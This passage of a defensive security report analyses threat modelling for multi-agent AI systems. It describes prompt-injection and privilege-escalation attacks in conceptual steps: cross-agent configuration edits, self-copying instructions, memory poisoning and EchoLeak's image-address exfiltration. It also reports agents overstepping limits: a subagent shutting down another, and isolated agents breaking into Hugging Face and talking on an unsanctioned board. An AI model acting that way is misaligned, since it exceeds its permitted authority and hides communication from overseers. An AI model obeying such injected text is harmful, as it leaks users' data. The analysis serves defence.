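| A child never has more rights than its parent, and types of subject cannot create each other in a circle | Yes, for the limited class of systems studied |
| Take-grant rules only | Yes, in linear time |

If agents can create new agents without limit, assuming that attackers never lose what they gain is therefore not enough to make the question answerable.

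Real agent systems have commands with several conditions. A company might let Records borrow the login only if a staff member has approved it and the ticket is still open. Agents also commonly create other agents. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) examined three open-source frameworks whose agents start subagents. By default, OpenClaw doesn't let a subagent start more of them, but its main agent can start one after another.

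No computer can run an unlimited number of agents, so the proof's assumption of unlimited creation never strictly holds. Capping the number of agents and tools makes the safety question decidable, because the matrix can then take only a finite number of forms, though that number can be enormous. With three agents, six tools and a single right to use a tool, there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible matrices, which a program can check one by one. With 20 agents and 60 tools, there are 2¹²⁰⁰, or more than 10³⁶¹.

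A cap helps much more if the analyst also ignores deletions, so that permissions only accumulate. If each of the 20 agents starts with three of the 60 tools, the calculation can add at most 1,140 more permissions before it stops. As in an attack graph, ignoring deletions can add false alarms but can't cause the analyst to miss a harm. For example, a single-use approval might let Records borrow either the mail login or the website login, but the calculation would give it both.

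Cai and colleagues go further and propose a registry that permanently fixes each subagent's permissions by role when the subagent starts. A parent can't give a child permissions that the parent lacks. The analyst could then check a short list of roles, however many agents the system starts. Cai and colleagues explain how the registry would stop two of their four attacks, one in which a subagent used tools that its task didn't require and one in which a subagent shut down another. They propose separate measures for the two attacks that exploit memory, and they don't report a trial of the registry. Under the rule about parents, an agent that could start Reader, Records and Sender would itself need all six tools, so it could leak data on its own if an outsider's text reached it.

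All these results require rules that software enforces. In one test, Cai and colleagues told an OpenClaw subagent in ordinary language to stop another subagent that was running a task. It found and stopped the other subagent, although the intended design gives that authority only to a parent or the main agent. An analyst who modelled the intended rules would have concluded that this couldn't happen.

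### Agents that reconfigure other agents

In September 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated that one agent can widen another's permissions. His Embrace The Red post *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* describes a developer who uses two coding agents, GitHub Copilot and Claude Code, on the same project. Hidden text in something Copilot reads makes it edit Claude Code's configuration. The next time the developer starts Claude Code, it loads the new settings and runs the attacker's code. Claude Code can then loosen Copilot's settings.

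The configuration file is the channel between the agents, so neither has to send the other a message. The first agent has permission to write to this file and treats it as an ordinary one. Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, notes that sensible agents had by then stopped editing their own settings, but that running several agents on one system undoes this protection.

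Rehberger reported the demonstration to Microsoft, which did not consider it severe enough for an immediate fix. He recommends preventing agents from accessing each other's configuration and asking the user before an agent writes to hidden settings files. His post demonstrates the technique on one pair of products and gives no success rate. Kaplan (2026), in *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents*, tested the same technique and found that it still worked even as agents got better at protecting themselves.

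An agent can also use another agent's permissions without changing them. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Control the Chain, Secure the System* describes a case that the security company AppOmni disclosed in October 2025. Agents in ServiceNow's Now Assist can discover one another while they run, and an attacker could use an agent with few privileges to enlist one with more and extract data. A diagram drawn before the system runs might show no channel between those two agents.

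### Inherited memory and self-copying instructions

Subagents can inherit instructions as well as permissions. Cai and colleagues told OpenClaw's main agent to read out a certain file whenever a message contained a keyword. They then had it start a subagent whose only job was to tell jokes about history. When they sent the subagent the keyword, it read out the file too. OpenClaw had copied the main agent's whole conversation into the new agent, so an instruction injected into the main agent could reach every subagent that started with such a copy.

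Models from five more vendors, including GPT-5.2-Codex, were all susceptible to the same attacks. The paper doesn't give success rates, and its threat model assumes that the attacker has already compromised one agent. The other two frameworks, Hermes and Agent Zero, start each subagent with a short description of its role, so an injected instruction spreads only if the parent includes it.

A self-copying instruction can spread without the framework copying it, because it tells each agent that reads it to do something and to repeat the instruction in its own output, where the next agent will read it. Cai and colleagues credit *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) with demonstrating this spread between language models. They also cite Lupinacci and colleagues, who found that models complied with every malicious request from a fellow agent, including models that resisted the same injection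 when it came directly.

Whether such an instruction spreads widely depends on how many others each agent writes to. Paul and Nandy reported that injection from one agent to another worked 31% of the time. At that rate, an agent that writes to four others passes the instruction to 1.24 of them on average, and the number of affected agents tends to grow. With three recipients, the average is 0.93 and the spread tends to die out. Repeated messages would raise these averages, and newer models may lower them.

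A self-copying instruction adds no paths to a list built on the assumption that every agent relays what it receives. It makes long paths more plausible, though, because each agent receives the whole instruction.

Lasting memory causes a different problem, since an agent can follow an instruction long after receiving it. Deng and colleagues planted a false rule in OpenClaw's memory, and the agent kept refusing harmless requests in later sessions. Chu cites a 2025 attack that used only ordinary queries and got its text into an agent's memory 98.2% of the time. Lin and colleagues tried 40 attacks on the way Hermes updates its own memory and skills. All 40 persisted, and the framework's security scanner blocked only one. These figures measure how often planted text gets in and stays, not how often it later causes harm.

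For the support desk, removing read_inbox and fetch_page may therefore come too late. If Records has already saved an outsider's instruction in its memory, the leak can start from there, and the company would have to clear the memory as well as block the entry tools.

### Checking each change before it takes effect

Harrison and colleagues suggested that anyone about to give away a right should first test what could follow. The tester adds the right to a copy of the matrix, removes the subjects trusted not to pass it on, and checks whether the right could spread further. The same test works for agents, although no agent that reads outsiders' text belongs among the trusted ones. The company's software would do the following:

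1. Hold the proposed change, such as a new tool, login or subagent.
2. Write it as new facts for the attack graph.
3. Apply the rules to the new facts and see whether any named harm becomes possible.
4. Allow the change, refuse it or ask a person.

The model has to include the company's existing defences. R1 to R4 already derive a leak at the support desk, so a yes-or-no check would find nothing new when Records borrowed the mail login. If the analyst leaves out Sender's exit tools because a person approves everything that goes through them, the check finds a leak only after the change.

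Checking again after each change takes little computation if the program only checks whether a harm is possible and doesn't list the paths again. For the 20 agents in the earlier example, the graph has at most 820 rule nodes, so even rebuilding it from scratch after each of 1,000 changes a day would create at most 820,000 rule nodes a day. When a change only adds facts, the program can keep its earlier results and derive what else follows. When a change removes a permission, the program has to recalculate or keep track of what each fact depends on, because a fact may still hold for another reason.

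The larger burden is on people's time. Someone has to decide which roles each new tool can play, because automatic labels can produce mostly false alarms, as they did in Wang and colleagues' study of skills. Staff who keep dismissing false alarms may start approving everything.

In another test by Cai and colleagues, OpenClaw's main agent read a file marked "safe" and recorded that it had verified it. Meanwhile, a subagent had changed the file to "compromised", but the record still listed it as safe. The researchers suggest a shared log of changes, which the framework would check when an agent commits its result. The log would also help when the company withdraws an instruction or a permission, because subagents already running may still be using an old copy.

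A check also misses any change that doesn't pass through it. Software that monitors only tool installations would treat Copilot's edit to Claude Code's settings as a routine file write. The analyst should therefore treat permission to write to an agent's configuration as permission to give that agent anything the configuration can enable.

The company can avoid most of the repeated checks by assuming from the start that agents have made every change they can. For the support desk, the analyst would assume on the first day that Records has the mail login, and would find all 12 paths at once. This works poorly if agents can install anything from a public directory, because every agent would then count as having all three kinds of tool. If agents can install only from an approved list, the analyst can do the calculation once for the whole list and repeat it when the company changes the list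 or the delegation rules.

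## How complete the resulting lists are

The support desk's list began with eight misuse paths. When the analyst gave two tools a second label, six more appeared, all of which leaked customers' mail. Those six had existed from the start. The analyst had applied the method correctly the first time, but the inventory was missing the two extra labels.

### Complete relative to the model or to the world

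A list is complete relative to the model if it contains every path that the diagram and the rules allow, and complete relative to the world if it contains every path that could happen in the running system. The support desk's first list was complete relative to the model, since it contained all eight paths that rules R1 to R4 allow. It was incomplete relative to the world because it left out a path by which an outsider could already have made Reader use fetch_page to send out customers' mail.

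Let L be the list, M the paths in the model and W the paths in the world. The real paths missing from the list are then

(paths in W but not in M) + (paths in both W and M but not in L)

The left-hand term counts errors in the model, and the right-hand term counts oversights by the analyst. A program such as MulVAL can remove the analyst's oversights by applying every rule to every fact, but it can't supply a fact that is missing from the model.

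A list that includes every path in the model also includes every real path if the model contains them all. Assuming that every agent obeys injected instructions helps, because it covers whatever the agents might do, but it does not cover tools and channels that nobody wrote down. Such gaps are harder to find when analysts leave their assumptions unstated, which they usually do, according to *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling* (Van Landuyt and Joosen, 2021).

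### Precision and recall

Nobody has a complete list of misuse paths, so researchers compare a threat list with a reference set of attacks found by other means. Precision is still the share of entries on the list that are real, but recall becomes the share of attacks in the reference set that the list contains.

Suppose testers attack the support desk without seeing the list. They get six of the eight listed paths to work and also find four unlisted ones: two that use only Reader's tools, the leak caused by the shifted column of addresses, and one in which a staff member orders Records and Sender to leak a file. The list's precision is 6/8 = 75% and its recall is 6/10 = 60%.

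Both figures could change. The two listed paths that failed might work with different wording, which would raise the precision. The recall is measured only against attacks that the testers found, and they may also have missed some.

Two teams that work separately can compare their lists to estimate how many paths both have missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. If one team finds 12 paths, the other finds 10, and six are on both lists, the second team has found half of the first team's paths. Its 10 paths are then probably about half of the total, which suggests 20 paths altogether. The teams have found 16 between them, so about four are still missing. The estimate is too low if both teams tend to miss the same paths, as they might if they use the same catalogue.

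### What students missed with STRIDE

Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen (2015), in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, measured precision and recall with 57 master's students over three years. In the first two years, 41 students in ten teams used STRIDE on a digital publishing system for newspapers. The researchers decided which threats in STRIDE's detailed checklists applied to the system, then checked each team's report against them.

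| | First two years | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 4 |
| System | No security controls | Login and access controls |
| Precision | 81% | 76% |
| Recall | 36% | 31% |

In the first two years, the average student team found 21.1 correct threats, reported 4.9 incorrect ones and missed 38.7. The best team found 53 of 55 applicable threats, and the worst found 8 of 60. Excluding the best team, average recall was 29%. Teams that spent longer did not find more correct threats, and the students seemed unaware of how many they had missed.

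The low recall reflects threats the students overlooked, because the reference set came from the same checklists they were using. A real threat missing from the checklists would not have lowered anyone's score. Experienced analysts might miss fewer threats, although these students had more training than the two hours or less that was reportedly typical at Microsoft.

### Known vulnerabilities as the reference set

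In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) used the known vulnerabilities in two deliberately flawed practice applications, AzureGoat (seven) and VulnBank (63), as their reference set instead of a threat catalogue. They compared Microsoft's threat modelling tool, which applies STRIDE automatically, with ThreMoLIA, their own tool based on GPT-5. An expert counted a vulnerability as covered if at least one threat on the list described it or the condition that made it exploitable.

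| Tool | AzureGoat | VulnBank | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's tool | 4 of 7 | 35 of 63 | 39 of 70 (56%) |
| ThreMoLIA without extra documents | 7 of 7 | 46 of 63 | 53 of 70 (76%) |
| ThreMoLIA, best result for each application | 7 of 7 | 58 of 63 | 65 of 70 (93%) |

Microsoft's tool works through its whole threat library, whereas students might tire and skip entries. It still missed 31 vulnerabilities, including all ten in VulnBank's AI customer support, so a tool can apply every entry in its library and miss much of what is wrong with a system.

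The 93% is a favourable figure for ThreMoLIA. For VulnBank, it combines the results of two configurations that had extra documentation. Adamov and colleagues also did not count false positives, so a tool could have raised its score by listing more threats. GPT-5 may have seen both applications in training, although the researchers renamed them to reduce that risk. The test also concerned separate vulnerabilities, and a list could include the weakness at every step of Path 1 without connecting the steps.

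### Lists written by language models

Language models did worse when the reference set came from human analysts. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models from six tools with those of novice and expert analysts for two systems that use biometric login. The tools performed poorly by comparison, especially on the threats that experts had found. This is consistent with the ThreMoLIA result, because the deliberate flaws in a practice application may be easier to anticipate than the threats that experts identify.

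A human reference set can also be incomplete. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* tested three models on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats. The models produced some plausible threats that were not among the 745. A scoring program would count these as mistakes unless someone checked them.

Having people check a language model's output doesn't guarantee precision. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) describes a pilot study with 41 participants in which the groups with access to a language model reported more false threats. Those participants all accepted the model's first answer, and most had little security experience, so the result may not apply to experts.

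Some evaluations do not measure completeness. *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) tested how well five models could sort threats into STRIDE's categories, but the models did not have to find the threats. The best accuracy was 72%. The quality scores for ThreatForest's attack trees also concern only what the trees contain. Leo and colleagues had the program match its attack steps to known techniques, and the matches included 89 different techniques. That count is weak evidence of coverage because the panel of models that scored the trees considered only 29% of the matches defensible.

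According to a post on the Shostack + Friends blog, extra documents and tuning may make a model's threat modelling dramatically more reliable but still not reliable enough.

### Building the model from code

The best way to reduce errors in the model may be to take its facts from the system itself. Santra, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *ACaM*, cite research that found that a tool's description didn't match its code in 10% to 13% of cases. If mismatches occurred independently at that rate in the support desk's six tools, the chance of at least one would be 47% to 57%. Not every mismatch matters for security, but an analyst who labels tools from their descriptions can't tell which ones do.

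ACaM, published in November 2026, reads an agent's code and builds a graph of what its tools can access and where the data can go. In one example, a tool fetches news and stores its password for the news service in shared memory. Another tool sends everything in that memory to a server that holds users' preferences. The password therefore reaches a server that doesn't need it, although neither tool's description mentions this.

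To test ACaM, Santra and colleagues planted chains of this kind in real agents. ACaM scored 0.980 for reconstructing them, compared with 0.903 for the best method that used only a language model and at most 0.342 for methods that used only conventional code analysis. In 43 unmodified agents, nine of them multi-agent systems, it also found 123 paths that led to running code or exposing passwords. The researchers confirmed by hand that each path existed in the code.

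The planted chains are a useful reference set because the researchers knew exactly where they were. But the researchers also thought of these chains, so the 0.980 doesn't measure how many unknown chains ACaM would miss. ATAG's test had a similar limit because its researchers had staged the attacks. The 123 other paths are better evidence that ACaM finds paths nobody planted, but recall can't be calculated from them because the total number of such paths is unknown.

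ACaM doesn't cover code that changes itself after deployment, remote services whose code it can't read, or code written to defeat analysis. It marks code it can't interpret as unknown, which is safer than leaving it out because the analyst can see where the model is incomplete.

### AGATE's attack records as a test set

A better test of recall would use attacks that others have already tried on agents. In *AGATE*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a collection of 153 attack records they used to develop a program that checks agents' tool calls.

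| Records | Contents |
|---|---|
| 76 | 29 earlier attack chains and 47 direct instructions to an agent |
| 49 | 23 attacks described openly in the text, and 26 hidden in routine wording and files |
| 28 | Further chains from four later batches |

An attack was recorded whether the agent was observed carrying it out or refusing it, so the 153 records are not a count of successful attacks. The 23 openly described attacks succeeded in 12 of 46 runs, and the 26 hidden ones succeeded in 23 of 52. Only 17 of the 77 recorded attacks in the last two groups worked on both platforms that Zhang and colleagues used.

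The collection could support a limited test of recall. An analyst would get a description of each system, without the attack, and list the system's misuse paths. Someone else would check how many of the successful attacks were on the list. The 47 direct instructions would add little, because many systems are open to a user who simply asks for something harmful. The test would also have to exclude single-step attacks, since they don't show whether a method can connect steps.

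Many of the records come from published incidents and studies, which catalogue authors may also have read. A high score could therefore mean only that the catalogue already included the attacks. Attacks discovered after the analyst finished the list would be a fairer test. Other researchers would also need the records and full system descriptions, but the paper cites the archive only as an anonymised artefact.

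The collection is much less suitable for measuring precision. In three of the later batches, Zhang and colleagues tried 20 candidates and kept the 14 that worked on at least one platform. A list that includes one of the other six is not necessarily wrong, because they ran each one only once per platform, and some attacks gave different results when repeated.

The records include kinds of attack that existing tests rarely cover. Of the 77 later records, 15 involve spread to other agents or machines, and eight involve damage to an agent's memory or other lasting context. Chu found that none of ten security benchmarks for agents tested attacks that continue across sessions or lie dormant. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews 40 core benchmarks and notes that none puts several agents in a live or containerised environment with open-ended authority.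 *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) matches attacks from 22 studies to a common list of threats, which could help extend the collection.

### Whether the methods would have found EchoLeak

EchoLeak was an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an employee's mail and files. Aim Security disclosed it in June 2025, and Microsoft fixed the flaw. An outsider sent an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot retrieved the email along with private material and put some of that material in the web address of an image. The employee's browser requested the image automatically, which sent the data out without the employee clicking anything.

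Microsoft had limited the sites from which Copilot's answers could load images. The researchers got around this by sending the request through an approved Microsoft service.

| Method | What it would have listed | Input needed for the whole path |
|---|---|---|
| Threat catalogue | Prompt injection and data leakage, as separate entries | A flow from the browser to outside image servers, and someone to connect the entries |
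| Attack tree | The path, if the analyst knew that an image address can carry data | A leaf for the image request, including requests through approved sites |
| Attack graph | The path, once the facts included an exit | A fact that displaying an answer can send data out |
| Tool combinations | Nothing, if the analyst labelled only tools that Copilot could call | An exit label for displaying images |

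R1 to R4 can represent this attack with one agent and three facts: an entry tool that reads mail, a private-data tool that searches files, and an exit that displays images. The program derives the leak in three rounds, but it finds no leak if the image display is missing from the facts.

An analyst could have known that image addresses can carry data out of a system, because researchers had used them to get data out of chatbots since 2023. The approved service that forwarded requests would have been harder to find. An analyst who trusted the restriction on images would probably have removed image addresses from the threat model as a way out for data. The list could then have included every path in the threat model and still have missed EchoLeak.

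These answers benefit from hindsight. Dehghantanha's survey includes both malicious instructions in retrieved content and data leakage, but it appeared in 2026, so its coverage of EchoLeak is not evidence of foresight. OWASP's first list of threats to agents would be a fairer catalogue to test because it came out in February 2025, before EchoLeak was disclosed, provided that the analysts did not already know about the attack.

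### A channel that was not on the diagram

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board.

If a diagram shows 1,200 agents with no channels between them, none of the four methods would list a path from one agent to another. But if every agent can read from and write to a shared board that the diagram omits, the board connects 1,200 × 1,199 = 1,438,800 ordered pairs of agents. Applying the rules more carefully to the same diagram would not reveal these connections.

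To find such channels, an analyst has to look for every place that one agent can write to and another can read from, whatever the designers intended. Tests and operating logs can then show whether the agents use these channels.

### Whether an incomplete list can still direct defences

Defenders of threat modelling can reply that a list doesn't have to be complete to be useful. A defence chosen to block one path often stops other paths that share a step with it, including some that nobody has listed.

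In the support desk example, suppose the analyst has found only Paths 1 to 4, which all start with read_inbox. The smallest blocking set for this list is read_inbox alone. Removing it stops the four listed paths but none of the other four, which start with fetch_page. Removing both exit tools would stop all eight. The smallest blocking set for an incomplete list can therefore be a poor defence against the paths missing from it.

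Even with all eight paths, the list doesn't show which of the three minimal blocking sets is best against unlisted attacks. The four extra paths the testers found in the earlier example provide a check.

| Tools removed | Listed paths stopped | Unlisted paths stopped |
|---|---|---|
| read_inbox and fetch_page | 8 of 8 | 3 of 4 |
| query_customers and read_files | 8 of 8 | 2 of 4 |
| send_mail and post_web | 8 of 8 | 2 of 4 |

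Removing the entry tools stops both paths that use only Reader's tools. It also stops the leak caused by the shifted addresses, because the customer's question arrives through the inbox. It doesn't stop the staff member, who can instruct Records and Sender directly. Removing either of the other two sets would stop the staff member and the leak caused by the shifted addresses, but not the two paths that use only Reader's tools.

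A missing path can also make a defence look more effective than it is. In MATRA's booking website example, the developer added the sandbox and restricted email. An analyst who did not know that links in Telegram could carry data would then have lowered the risk score to 3, even though the customer records could still have leaked.

Attacks may also move to a route that remains open. Zhang and colleagues report that after a deployment of OpenClaw restricted command execution, successful attack chains through reading tools rose from three to eight. They caution that they did not compare the same attacks before and after, so the figures don't measure how many attacks moved.

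There is some evidence that analysts can choose what to leave out. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) reports an industrial case study in which analysts who considered risk from the start found twice as many high-priority threats as those who assessed it at the end. The second group found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished earlier. The study found no difference in how productively the two groups found high-priority threats, so the first group may have found more of them only because it spent longer. An incomplete list can therefore contain many of the threats that matter most, provided that the analysts judge the priorities correctly.

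A company can hold back some known attacks to test whether defences chosen from an incomplete list also protect its system against attacks missing from that list. One team chooses defences based on the remaining attacks, and another checks how many of the held-back attacks those defences stop. The held-back attacks should differ in more than their wording. If they all entered through the inbox and sent data out by email, a good result would be little evidence that the defences could stop an attack like EchoLeak, in which the data left through an image.
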